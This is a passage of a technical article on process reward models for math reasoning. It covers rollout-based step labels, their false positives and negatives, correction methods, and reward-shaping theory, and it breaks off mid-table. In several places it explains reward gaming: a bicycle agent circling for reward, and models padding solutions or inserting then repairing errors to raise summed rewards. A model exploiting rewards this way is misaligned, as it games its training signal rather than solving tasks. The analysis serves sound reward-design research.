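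Sun, Li and colleagues prove that no other unbiased estimate based only on the *N* successes and failures has a lower variance than the soft label, so any improvement needs additional information. EpicPRM weights the rollouts using the probabilities that the completer assigned to their words. This can't completely eliminate the influence of chance, contrary to what Sun, Du and colleagues say, because the estimate still depends on which rollouts the completer happened to write.

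The method of Sun, Li and colleagues, called ComMCS, gets its extra information from the rollouts for the next step, which the labeling procedure has to produce anyway. The value of a prefix equals the average value after the next step, so the next step's label is also an unbiased estimate of the current value, provided the same policy chose that step. ComMCS combines the two:

combined label = *c* × (current label) + (1 − *c*) × (next label)

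The next label should get less weight because it is a noisier estimate of the current value, since it also depends on which step the policy happened to write. Suppose the current value is 0.5, there are eight rollouts per prefix, and the values after possible next steps have a standard deviation of 0.2. The best weight *c* on the current label is then about 0.68, which lowers the standard error from 0.18 to 0.15. In practice that standard deviation is unknown, so ComMCS estimates it from the PRM's own predictions, assuming a bell-shaped distribution, and keeps the original label if no weight appears to reduce the variance.

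Sun, Li and colleagues labeled 180,000 solutions with eight rollouts per step and trained PRMs with and without the method. They tested the PRMs by Best-of-32 selection on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With the method, accuracy rose from 23.6% to 25.8% for the PRM built on a DeepSeek model and stayed at 29.0% for the one built on a Qwen model. In beam search on the same problems, the method added 0.8 points for the DeepSeek-based PRM and 1.4 for the Qwen-based one. The gains are modest, but the method requires no additional rollouts.

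The method is less suited to progress labels, because mixing part of the next value into the current label shrinks the measured difference between them. If the next label stays unchanged, a weight of 0.68 on the current value reduces both the measured progress and its error to 68% of their original size, so the progress is no easier to detect.

### Learning how reliable a score is

A soft label of 0.5 can come from one success in two rollouts or from 50 in 100. BetaPRM, which Li and colleagues introduced in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, keeps the counts. For each prefix it predicts two numbers, a mean success probability μ and a concentration κ that expresses how certain the prediction is. Together they define a Beta distribution, a bell- or U-shaped curve over the possible success values between 0 and 1. The model of the data is:

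*q* ~ Beta(μκ, (1 − μ)κ), *K* ~ Binomial(*N*, *q*)

*q* is the unknown success value, and *K* is the number of successful rollouts out of *N*. Training maximizes the probability of the observed *K* under the predicted distribution. A penalty also discourages high certainty when μ is far from *K*/*N*.

The PRM can learn little about certainty from a single count, so it has to learn from many similar prefixes. Suppose these prefixes average 8 successes in 16 completions. If they all had a success value of 0.5, their counts would have a standard deviation of 2. If the counts vary more than this, the values must differ in ways that the PRM can't predict, and a lower κ fits better. For example, a standard deviation of 4 corresponds to κ = 4.

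Li and colleagues trained BetaPRM on the image-problem dataset with 16 rollouts per step and compared it with a standard PRM trained on soft labels. Across four base models, BetaPRM's average Best-of-16 accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher, while its F1 for detecting wrong steps differed by at most 1.2 points. Part of the accuracy gain may come from the ranking rule, because BetaPRM's rule penalized uncertain steps, while the standard PRM's used only the average score.

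They also used the uncertainty to decide how many solutions to sample. Their program stops when the best solution is reliably ahead of all others, and otherwise rewrites a competing solution from a weak or uncertain step. It used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always sampling 16 solutions and was slightly more accurate. The program was less accurate on all four benchmarks when it calculated uncertainty from a standard PRM's score alone, so the learned concentration appears to carry useful information.

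Choosing how many completions to sample depends on the actual size of the scores. In plain Best-of-N, only their order matters, as Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Know What You Don't Know*. They use the formula log(1 − *C*) / log(1 − *p*) to calculate how many tries a model needs to find at least one right answer with probability *C*, where *p* is its chance of success per try. For *C* = 0.95 and *p* = 0.3, this gives nine tries. If a PRM overestimates *p* as 0.6, the formula gives only four, and the real chance of finding a right answer falls to 76%.

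Park and colleagues found that even leading PRMs often overestimate success in this way, especially on hard and unfamiliar problems. They retrained the last layer of existing PRMs on rollout success rates to predict several quantiles, such as a value that the true success rate exceeds 90% of the time. A program can then use this cautious estimate to set its budget. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) uses a different method that guarantees the quantiles are in the right order. For PRMs that already ranked solutions well, it produced more accurate probabilities than Park and colleagues' method.

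Predicting uncertainty doesn't necessarily make the success estimates more accurate. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, retested BetaPRM with three training runs per method. Its average Best-of-16 accuracy was 55.7%, against 55.0% for a standard PRM, but its predicted probabilities were further from the success rates measured with rollouts, with an average squared error of 0.225 against 0.209. Their method, which combines several predictions and gives more weight to low ones, reached 56.5% accuracy and an error of 0.173.

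Qiao and colleagues divide a score's error into two parts. The first is the gap between the score and the completer's chance of success, which more rollouts and better training can reduce. The second is the gap between the completer's chance of success and that of the model whose solutions the PRM scores, which remains even with unlimited rollouts. When they measured success with a small, weak model, the PRM's scores were too high on average, on problems like those in its training data and on unfamiliar ones.

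## How the completing model changes the label, and why wrong steps earn credit

A success value depends on both the prefix and the completer, so the same line of text can have very different values under two completers. In the shirt example, the completer recovered from the false subtraction "40 − 10 = 20" in 30% of rollouts. Suppose that a strong completer nearly always corrects the error, while a weak one never does and adds the tax to 20. These values are also invented.

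| Completer | Value before step 2 | Value after step 2 | Progress | Chance of a positive hard label with 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.99 | 0.95 | −0.04 | nearly 100% |
| Original | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.50 | 94% |
| Weak | 0.60 | 0.00 | −0.60 | 0% |

The subtraction is wrong in all three rows. Only the weak completer produces the label a human annotator would give, and it does so because it can't recover from the error. On a harder problem, the same weakness leads to a negative label for a valid step that the completer can't build on.

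If a completer always reached the right answer from a valid prefix and never from an invalid one, its hard labels would match the correctness labels for prefixes. Real language models are unlikely to behave this way, because the skill that lets a model finish a hard problem also helps it detect mistakes.

### Two kinds of label error

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* calls the two mistakes false positives and false negatives. A false positive is a wrong step that gets a positive label because a rollout recovers from it. A false negative is a valid step that gets a negative label because the rollouts fail later.

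The paper illustrates both with scores from a PRM trained on uncorrected rollout labels. In one problem, the task is to find the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution correctly divides out 3 and 7 but then treats the remaining 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. The PRM gives this step 88.9 out of 100. In another solution, a step correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10, but the PRM gives it only 40.3. These scores are the trained model's outputs rather than the labels themselves, so some of the error may have arisen in training.

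Rollouts can reach the right answer after an incorrect step in several ways. The completer may explicitly correct the mistake and redo the line, or it may continue with the right number without mentioning the mistake. The false statement may also play no part in the rest of the solution, or a second mistake may cancel it. A program that checks only the final answer credits the incorrect step in all of these cases.

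### Why more rollouts don't solve the problem

If the completer repairs a wrong step in 10% of rollouts, at least one of *N* rollouts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9^*N*. The step therefore gets a positive hard label 34% of the time with four rollouts, 57% with eight and 81% with 16. More rollouts make false positives more common and false negatives rarer, so the effect on overall accuracy depends on the mix of steps. Suppose 80% of the steps in a dataset are valid, with a success value of 0.50, and the other 20% are wrong, with a value of 0.10.

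| | *N* = 4 | *N* = 8 | *N* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps with a positive label | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| Valid steps with a negative label | 6% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
| Overall accuracy of the hard labels | 88% | 88% | 84% |

Accuracy peaks at 89% with six rollouts. With more rollouts, it falls towards 80%, the accuracy you would get by labelling every step as correct.

A soft label settles at the success value as *N* grows, rather than drifting upwards like this. But that value may not indicate whether the step is right. A wrong step on an easy problem and a valid step on a hard one can both have a value of 0.30. The number of successful rollouts then follows the same distribution for both steps, so no threshold on the soft label can reliably separate them, even with a million rollouts.

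We need other information to tell the two steps apart, such as the text of the step or the value before it. If the wrong step lowered the value from 0.80 and the valid one raised it from 0.25, their progress clearly differs. But progress is also not a reliable substitute for correctness. The strong completer's value falls by only 0.04 after the false subtraction, whereas the valid but laborious multiplication in the 7^100 example lowered the value by 0.45.

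### Audits against human labels

Wang and colleagues checked Math-Shepherd's labeling method on 160 steps from GSM8K solutions, which they labeled by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as the completer and *N* = 4 rollouts, hard labels agreed with the human ones on 86% of steps, though the sample is small and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 91%. Accuracy declined with more rollouts, and the researchers suggest that false positives were the reason.

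Soft labels moved closer to the human labels as the number of rollouts grew, although PRMs trained on hard and soft labels performed about equally well. Larger completers also produced labels closer to the human ones. Completers did clearly worse when their training data left out the audited problems. This suggests that false negatives were an important source of error, since familiarity with a problem should mainly help a completer finish valid solutions.

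In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a larger audit on the 3,400 human-labeled solutions in ProcessBench. They used four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters as completers and ran eight rollouts after each step. They located the error at the first step from which all eight rollouts failed. They also had each completer solve every problem 16 times from the start, and called its success rate on those attempts its "self-confidence".

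Completers located the error too early mostly on problems where their self-confidence was low, which fits the explanation that they couldn't finish solutions that were still valid. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a strong mathematics model, located the error too late mostly on problems it usually solved, where it could often repair a mistake. Llama 3.1 8B's late locations were spread more evenly. On high-confidence problems, the completers usually placed the error close to its true location but tended to place it too late.

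Overall, Ding and colleagues put the share of noisy data at 51.8% with the Qwen model and 56.2% with the Llama model. These figures are closer to Math-Shepherd's 86% label accuracy than they appear, because finding the first error requires every label up to that point to be right. If each label were right 86% of the time, independently of the others, five in a row would be right only 47% of the time. ProcessBench also contains much harder problems than GSM8K.

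The noise-aware study compared hard labels from seven Qwen completers with human labels in the PRM800K test set. Accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%. The four mathematics models (1.5 or 7 billion parameters) had F1 scores of 0.650 to 0.698, while the three general-purpose models (7 to 32 billion) reached only 0.521 to 0.551. F1 here measures agreement on individual steps, unlike the ProcessBench metric.

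A bigger completer therefore doesn't guarantee better labels. Wang and colleagues found that it helps, but this may hold mainly where smaller completers often fail on valid steps. Where completers already solve most of the problems, extra skill may more often help them recover from wrong steps than finish from valid steps they would otherwise have failed.

### Positive labels that rest on few successes

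Positive labels are weakest when only one or two rollouts succeeded. In their study of problems with images, Li and colleagues found that solutions with low success rates made poorer training data, and they explain this statistically. They treat a step's true success rate as unknown, describe its plausible values with a Beta distribution and update that distribution with the number of successes. If all rates from 0 to 1 are equally plausible beforehand, then after one success in 16 rollouts there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 0.25. After eight successes, that probability is about 1%.

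Li and colleagues argue that such labels act like negative labels flipped to positive, because the few successes may come from later self-correction. They infer this from the training runs and a theoretical model, and human annotators didn't check the low-success steps separately. Their definition of a reliable label depends only on the success value, so it can't distinguish a wrong step that the model later corrects from a valid step on a hard problem. They acknowledge this ambiguity when they explain why stricter label thresholds made their PRMs worse.

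Their remedy is to choose which solutions to train on while leaving the labels unchanged. Each solution gets the score

(*p*(1 − *p*) + 0.05) × *R*,

where *p* is the share of its steps with a positive label and *R* is the average success rate of those steps. The first factor favors solutions that contain both kinds of label, and the second favors well-supported positives. For example, a solution with six positive steps out of eight scores 0.21 if *R* is 0.9 but only 0.02 if *R* is 0.1. A solution with only positive steps and an *R* of 0.9 scores 0.05.

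Both factors matter. When Li and colleagues trained on a quarter of the data, selecting it by the full score gave an F1 of 65.5 for detecting wrong steps, compared with 62.8 when selecting by *R* alone. The method makes the training data cleaner on average, but it still treats a recovered error with a high success rate as a reliable positive.

### What the corrections recover

SCAN both selects problems and changes the labels. A model writes 64 or 128 solutions to each problem, which gives a fairly precise estimate of its self-confidence, and SCAN keeps only the problems where self-confidence is high. If a solution's final answer is right, SCAN labels every step correct without checking any of them. If the answer is wrong, SCAN uses rollouts to locate the error. For the two steps before the error, it replaces the hard label with the success rate divided by the self-confidence, capped at 1.

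The division compensates for how often the completer fails on the problem in general. With the original completer, the label for the false subtraction would be 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. The division corrects much less for a completer's ability to repair mistakes. If the strong completer solves the problem 98% of the time from the start, the false line gets a label of 0.95/0.98, or 0.97. The complete shirt solution from the earlier example, which ends in the right answer, could enter the training data with its false subtraction labeled correct. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that Monte Carlo estimation cannot catch errors inside solutions that it judges entirely correct.

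On ProcessBench, SCAN reduced the share of noisy data from 56.2% to 19.1% for the Llama model and from 51.8% to 29.4% for the Qwen model. Part of the reduction probably comes from leaving out hard problems, which removes many false negatives. This would also explain why the Qwen model started with less noise than the Llama model but ended with more, since the errors it located too late were concentrated on the high-confidence problems that SCAN keeps.

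The noise-aware study tries to remove recovered errors directly. For each successful rollout, a language model judges whether a later step explicitly revises or rejects the step being labeled. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. The program then calculates the hard label as usual. In the shirt example, a rollout that continues with "Wait, 40 − 10 is 30" would no longer count as a success for step 2.

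With a 7-billion-parameter judge, this filter raised F1 for all seven completers, by 0.03 to 0.07 for the mathematics models and by 0.13 to 0.16 for the general-purpose ones. The larger gain suggests that explicit repairs caused many of the general-purpose models' extra errors. Even after filtering, only 67% to 69% of the labels agreed with the human ones.

The filtered label shows whether the completer can reach the right answer without openly taking the step back. That is closer to correctness than the ordinary success value, but it still depends on the completer. A valid step on a problem that the completer can't solve is still labeled negative, because the filter can only turn successes into failures. In the study's base-3 example, the valid step's score rises from 40.3 to 90.6 when the PRM is trained on filtered labels. The filter can't have changed the label of such a step from negative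 to positive, so the improvement must come from how training on the other labels changed the PRM.

To reduce the remaining noise, the study uses the PRM's scores to correct its training labels. After a first round of training, the study replaces any label that differs from the PRM's score by more than a set limit with that score, and training starts again. The limit starts at 0.3, so a label of 1 becomes 0.6 if the PRM's score is 0.6. It drops to 0.2 and then 0.1 in later rounds. Average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with ordinary rollout labels to 44.3 with the filter and 57.4 with the filter and relabeling.

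Relabeling can correct scattered mistakes, because the PRM learns from many similar steps and an isolated wrong label will stand out. But it adds no independent evidence about whether a step is correct. If the completer regularly repairs one kind of error without comment, most steps containing that error will be labeled positive. The PRM will learn to score them highly, so relabeling won't correct them. Methods that have a judge examine the step itself, such as the consensus filtering that Zhang and colleagues use, do add independent evidence, though they are subject to the judge's mistakes.

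### Completers that correct themselves

Reasoning models, trained to write long solutions and check their own work, might produce more false positives. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) ran an experiment that closely resembles rollout labeling. They took solutions that had reached the right answer, corrupted one step, removed everything after it and made the model continue. On GSM8K they changed a number or an arithmetic operation. On the other benchmarks they inserted verbal errors, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was right.

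Gemma 2 9B, which is not a reasoning model, still reached the right answer in 96% of continuations on GSM8K. The figure was 78% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and 59% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Recovery is therefore common even without reasoning training, at least on problems the model can solve. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary labeling, because Jia and Mu used only problems the model had already solved, and an inserted error may be easier to recover from than one the model makes itself.

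Jia and Mu attribute nearly all of the variation to task difficulty. When they changed numbers in a BIG-Bench Hard arithmetic task, 64.5% of continuations ended in a wrong answer, about 16 times the rate on GSM8K. The kind of error seems to matter too, since verbal errors in the same arithmetic task led to a wrong answer at most 24.2% of the time.

Their results also suggest that a filter for explicit corrections will miss most recovered errors on easy problems, if completers behave similarly when they label training data. On GSM8K, Gemma openly corrected the corrupted step in only 1.6% of continuations. In 94.5%, it ignored the error and still reached the right answer. How the judging model divides continuations between these two categories depends heavily on its instructions, but human annotators placed even more of them in the second category than the judge did.

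Jia and Mu ran the same test on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and found that corrupted steps led to wrong answers less often across the benchmarks. This supports the worry about false positives, although the models also differ in ways other than their reasoning training.

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared reasoning models with ordinary ones from the same model families. GPT-4o marked failures in their responses, such as invalid inferences and skipped steps. On MATH-500, the reasoning models still reached the right answer in 40.8% of responses with at least one failure, against 17.8% for the ordinary models. The reasoning models also recovered more often on two other benchmarks, and about equally often on two more. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning, the ordinary models recovered more often, at 24.5% against 11.1%.

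These rates are only a rough guide to how often a completer would recover from a wrong step. The list of failures includes "lucky guesses", defined as right answers reached by wrong reasoning, which always count as recoveries. The reasoning and ordinary models were also recovering from different mistakes, because each model made its own.

Two studies suggest that self-correction is less effective than it looks. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what reasoning models write after their first candidate answer and found that it mostly confirms the answer instead of correcting it. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that a wrong first step is usually followed by a wrong final answer. But a "step" in that study runs until the model writes "Alternatively", so it can be an entire approach to the problem. Neither finding rules out that models often repair single lines before reaching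 a candidate answer, and such repairs are enough to give a wrong line credit.

Reasoning models therefore probably produce more false positives on problems they can solve, but the size of the effect is uncertain. A direct test would use a reasoning model and its non-reasoning counterpart to label the same human-marked steps, then count false positives and false negatives separately. Neither Jia and Mu nor Nyandwi and colleagues did this.

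If solutions contain many repairs, another option is to give the credit to the step that makes the repair. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) proposes labeling a step incorrect if it builds on an earlier error, and correct if it fixes the error or starts a new, error-free approach. The shirt solution would get 1, 0, 1, 1. Rollouts alone can't assign the credit this way, because the success value after step 2 already includes the chance that step 3 will repair the mistake.

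### Why a search may keep a wrong step

If only the final answer matters, it may be correct to credit a wrong step that the model can recover from, and Wang and colleagues' definition counts such a step as good. Suppose a search can keep only one of two partial solutions. One contains a slip, but the model finishes it correctly 60% of the time. The other has no errors but is committed to the long multiplication, and the model finishes it correctly 15% of the time. Keeping only valid steps would reduce the search's chance of success from 60% to 15%.

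This argument requires success values that match the model running the search. Suppose the strong completer supplies the labels for the shirt problem and the weak one runs the search. The false sale price of 20 gets a value of 0.95, and the correct price of 30 might get 0.99, so a small error in the PRM's scores could reverse the order of the two. That would matter greatly to the weak model, which never recovers from the false price but might finish correctly from the true one 70% of the time.

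The argument also favors soft labels over hard ones, because a search has to rank prefixes by how likely they are to succeed. A PRM trained on the original completer's hard labels would give the false subtraction and its repair almost the same score, although the repaired prefix is three times as likely to end in the right answer.

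## What theory says about rewarding a value or a change in value

A search program compares step scores, but reinforcement learning usually adds them up. Training pushes the language model towards solutions with a high total, so each step reward can look sensible while the total favors the wrong solutions. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes an example from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

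### Rewards that cancel along the way

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that avoids this problem. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to every state. A move from state *s* to state *s*′ then earns the extra reward

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

The discount factor γ determines how much later rewards count. If γ = 1, later rewards count in full and the extra reward is the change in potential. The bicycle then loses on the way back what it gained on the way out, so riding a full circle earns no extra reward.

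For a solution that passes through the prefixes *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*_H, the extra rewards add up to

[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + [Φ(*s*_H) − Φ(*s*_H₋₁)] = Φ(*s*_H) − Φ(*s*₀)

Each potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so the sum "telescopes" to the first and last potentials. If the last potential is set to zero, the total is −Φ(*s*₀). This is the same for every solution to the problem, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the problem, any other change to the reward except rescaling may make a worse policy optimal.

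Progress fits this form when the potential is the state value V and the final answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each step before the last then earns the change in V, and the last step earns the outcome minus V just before that step. The rewards sum to the outcome minus V(*s*₀).

In the shirt example, any solution that ends in 33 therefore totals 0.30, as before, and any solution that ends in 22 totals −0.70. A policy that solves the problem with probability *p* averages 0.30*p* − 0.70(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.70, so it can raise its average only by solving the problem more often. The average is zero for the policy that the success values came from and 0.20 for one that succeeds 90% of the time.

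The potential doesn't need to be accurate. Suppose a PRM fails to detect the false subtraction and estimates a success value of 0.95 after step 2 instead of 0.30. Step 2 then receives +0.15 instead of −0.50, and the repair in step 3 receives −0.05 instead of +0.60. Training may reinforce the mistake at first, but the rewards still add up to 0.30. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the only requirement for tasks of finite length is that the potential be zero at the end.

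A developer can easily violate this requirement by adding changes in a PRM's score to the outcome reward and letting the PRM score the finished solution too. Suppose the changes have a weight of 2. A wrong solution with a final score of 0.9 gets 0 + 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, while a right one with a final score of 0.2 gets 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4. Subtracting the starting score lowers both totals equally, so the wrong solution still gets the higher reward. This can't happen if the final score always matches the outcome, because the changes then only give the outcome more weight.

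### What a good potential can improve

A potential can speed up learning even though it doesn't change the best policy. Klassen points out that the best policy's state value would be an ideal potential. Every state would then have a long-run value of zero under the new rewards, so the learner could judge a step without looking further ahead. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, rewards based on a potential have the same effect as better starting estimates of each action's value.

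Training methods for language models often adjust the policy directly, making steps more likely in proportion to the rewards that follow them. If the method credits each step with all rewards from that point on, the step's credit under progress rewards is the outcome minus the value of the prefix before it. Subtracting a number that depends only on the prefix is a standard way to reduce noise, and it leaves the average update unchanged. Progress rewards can therefore change the average update only if the algorithm uses them differently, for example by crediting each step with its own progress alone, which the telescoping argument doesn't cover.

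Real training also departs from the theorem in other ways. *TACO* (2026) trains language models to use tools and rewards the change in whether the model can answer correctly. Because the method rescales rewards across a group of attempts, the paper uses the theorem to argue for the form of the reward but claims no guarantee for the whole procedure.

It's less clear whether the guarantee holds if the PRM changes during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* cites a proof that it does, while *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard version no longer applies directly and recommends a fixed potential. The terms still cancel if a single version of the PRM scores the whole solution, but they may not if the PRM changes partway through, because the score after one step can then differ from the score before the next.

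### Why summed success values favor long solutions

Success values don't cancel when added, so a solution can earn more by having more steps. If every step is worth 0.9, three steps total 2.7 and ten total 9.0. A model can therefore earn another 0.9 by adding a valid remark that leaves its chance of success unchanged, whereas a reward for progress would give that remark zero. Nine such steps followed by a wrong final answer, worth 0, total 8.1, while a correct solution with values of 0.80, 0.90 and 1.00 totals 2.7.

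The shirt example shows that summing values can reward a mistake. The values of the four-step solution with the false subtraction add up to 0.80 + 0.30 + 0.90 + 1.00 = 3.00. A solution without mistakes, which goes straight from the discount to the sale price and then to the total, adds up to 0.80 + 0.90 + 1.00 = 2.70. The model receives 0.30 more for writing a false line and then correcting it. Under progress rewards, both solutions add up to 0.30.

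Summed correctness scores also encourage padding, since each valid restatement earns another point. More generally, repeated bonuses can favor longer attempts or delay their end, a problem that *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes for other tasks.

Averaging the step values instead of adding them helps in the shirt example, where the flawed solution averages 0.75 and the flawless one 0.90. But a model can still raise a low average by adding remarks where the value is high. Six remarks worth 0.90 each, placed after the repair, would lift the flawed solution's average from 0.75 to 0.84. Training experiments are needed to find out whether models learn to do this.

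### Any policy's advantage preserves the best policy

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proved a more general result about progress, or the advantage, measured under a policy μ. If the advantages are exact, the policy that maximizes their expected total also maximizes the original reward. This holds even if μ is a poor policy or is not the one being trained.

The proof uses a known identity, the performance difference lemma. If a policy π writes the solutions and each step earns its advantage under μ, the expected total is

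J(π) − J(μ)

where J is a policy's expected reward, here its success rate. Changing π has no effect on J(μ), so the same π maximizes both this difference and J(π). The formula *p* − 0.70 for the shirt problem is an instance of the lemma.

In practice, a PRM only approximates the advantages. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie bound the resulting loss, meaning how far the trained policy's expected reward falls short of the best policy's:

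loss ≤ 2*H*√*C* × ε + ε_alg

*H* is the number of steps, ε is the typical (root-mean-square) error of the learned advantages, and ε_alg is the shortfall from imperfect training on the learned rewards. *C*, which measures coverage, is the largest factor by which any policy could visit some prefix and step more often than they occur in the data used to measure ε. The factor of 2 arises because the learned rewards can be both too low for the best policy and too high for the trained one.

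The bound is a worst case and can be very loose. With ten steps, *C* = 4 and a typical error of only 0.01, the first term is 2 × 10 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.40, which would allow a success rate 40 percentage points below the best. The theorem also doesn't cover how quickly training works or which policy's advantages speed it up. If μ never succeeds, for example, its advantages are zero until the step that gives a right answer, so they contain no more information than the outcome.

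### A case where success values mislead

The same paper gives a two-step problem in which rewarding success values, or Q-functions, selects the wrong policy. The first step is a choice between plan B and plan C, and the second is a choice between a good and a bad finish. The expected rewards, which can be read as chances of a right answer, are 1 for the good finish and 0 for the bad one under plan B, and 2/3 and 1/2 under plan C. The policy μ chooses plan B but always takes the bad finish, whichever plan it is on.

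| Plan and finish | True reward | Sum of success values under μ | Sum of advantages under μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, good finish | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B, bad finish | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| C, good finish | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| C, bad finish | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

The success value of choosing plan B is 0, because μ's later steps would make it fail. Plan C gets 1/2 at the first step and keeps that credit when the second step earns 2/3. Plan C therefore has the highest total, even though choosing it loses 1/3 of the achievable reward. The advantages subtract the 1/2 before crediting the second step, so their totals match the true rewards, and the match is exact here because μ itself earns nothing.

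This failure arises because summing values counts early promise again at every later step, and because μ's mistakes make a good plan look bad. Padding isn't a cause, since all the solutions have two steps. With the best policy's success values, the good finishes would total 2 for plan B and 4/3 for plan C, and the ranking would be right.

The advantage of the first step alone also favors plan C, by 1/2 to 0, so a search that always takes the step with the most progress under μ would make the same mistake. The theorem covers only the total over a whole solution, so it doesn't justify ranking single steps by progress. The counterexample also doesn't show that success values are a bad guide for search or Best-of-N, which don't usually add them up.

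### Whether outcome data are enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's main theorem addresses a different question, whether a learner needs rewards for individual steps at all. They compare two datasets of recorded attempts, one that gives the reward for each step and one that gives only the total. They prove that, if the data cover the relevant situations well enough, learning from totals requires at most polynomially more data as the number of steps grows. For instance, the amount might grow with the cube of the number of steps, but it wouldn't double with each additional step.

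Their method fits step rewards that add up to the observed totals, uses them to fill in the missing rewards, and runs an ordinary learning algorithm on the completed data. Errors in two steps could cancel, so that the totals fit although the individual rewards are wrong. But if many attempts pass through the same state and continue in different ways, the errors before and after that state can't cancel in every combination. The totals therefore limit how much the errors can vary both before and after it. In the resulting bound, the amount of data needed to fill in the rewards to a given accuracy grows with *H*³ × *C*, so doubling the number of steps, *H*, multiplies it by eight.

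This theorem has limited relevance to the dispute over step scores because its "step data" are the true rewards of the steps, which add up to the total by definition. In a mathematics problem where only the final answer earns a reward, every earlier step has a true reward of zero, so step data would add no information. Human correctness labels differ because they can mark an error that was later corrected, which the outcome doesn't reveal.

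Coverage is also a much stronger requirement for text than for a robot or a board game, where many routes lead to the same state. Once two solutions differ, all their later prefixes differ too. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that when a model's state is its full text, covering states essentially means covering whole solutions. If the policy that collected the data has a 50% chance of writing the best policy's next step at each of ten steps, it writes the best solution once in 1,024 attempts on average, so *C* is at least 1,024. With 20 steps, *C* exceeds a million.

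The theorem also assumes a fixed dataset. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that collect their own data. It finds a similar near-equivalence when coverage is good, but it also constructs two-step problems in which totals are far less informative. In these problems, the number of attempts needed grows with the square of *d*, the number of dimensions in the reward function, if the learner sees a reward for each step, but exponentially in *d* if it sees only totals.

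Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that any practical advantage of step supervision probably comes from shortcomings of current algorithms. That is plausible but goes beyond their proof, which doesn't account for computing costs or the noise of actual training. Developers also have to work with the algorithms that exist.

### The case for success values as a ranking

Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, defend success values for a different purpose, which is telling correct steps from wrong ones. Their Process Q-value Model (PQM) scores a step by the log-odds of success, a rescaling that preserves the order. They make two assumptions about an ideal policy:

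- After a correct prefix, the next step is much more likely to be correct than wrong.
- The policy is more likely to reach the right answer from a correct prefix than from a wrong one.

From these they derive a ranking of the steps within one solution. If *c*₁, *c*₂, … are the correct steps in order, *w*₁, *w*₂, … are the wrong ones, and Q₀ is the value at the start, then

… < Q(*w*₂) < Q(*w*₁) ≪ Q₀ < Q(*c*₁) < Q(*c*₂) < …

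The value before a step is the average of the values that may follow it, weighted by their probability. Suppose the policy succeeds 80% of the time after a correct step and 20% after a wrong one, and writes a correct step 90% of the time. The value before the step is then 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.74. A correct step raises it by 0.06, and a wrong step lowers it by 0.54. The first mistake therefore changes the value much more than a correct step does.

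The original shirt solution fits the ranking, because only its wrong step has a value below the starting value. So a recovered error is compatible with the theorem as long as recovery isn't too likely. With the strong completer from the earlier example, the order holds only narrowly, with values of 0.98 at the start and 0.95 after the false subtraction. A literally ideal policy would repair every mistake and succeed from any prefix. All values would then be 1, which contradicts the second assumption.

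The derivation also assumes that all correct steps at a given point are equally promising. The long multiplication in the 7^100 example is correct, yet it lowers the success value below its starting level. The ranking is therefore plausible for typical correct and wrong steps but doesn't hold for every step.

Li and Li tested their assumptions using Llama 3.1 70B as a stand-in for the ideal policy. They sampled 32 rollouts after each step of 256 solutions, half of them correct. The success rate was generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones. But they counted every prefix of a rejected solution as wrong, and they used rollouts from a second model to judge whether the next step was correct. They also excluded the first five steps because the second model was more likely to correct itself there and produce misleading labels. The test therefore provides little evidence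 about recovered errors.

### What the PQM experiments compare

PQM learns from Math-Shepherd's hard labels. For each correct step, the training loss is

−log [exp(Q_c) / (Σ exp(Q_earlier) + Σ exp(Q_wrong + ζ))]

The first sum covers the starting value and the correct steps up to and including the current one, and the second covers all the wrong steps. The loss is low when each correct step scores higher than the earlier correct steps and exceeds the wrong ones by more than the margin ζ. The standard PRM in the comparison was trained on the same data but classified each step separately.

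Li and Li tested both by Best-of-128 selection on MATH-500, ranking each solution by its lowest step score. The table shows the results for three models that wrote the solutions.

| Model that wrote the solutions | One solution | Standard PRM | PQM, ζ = 2 | PQM, ζ = 4 |
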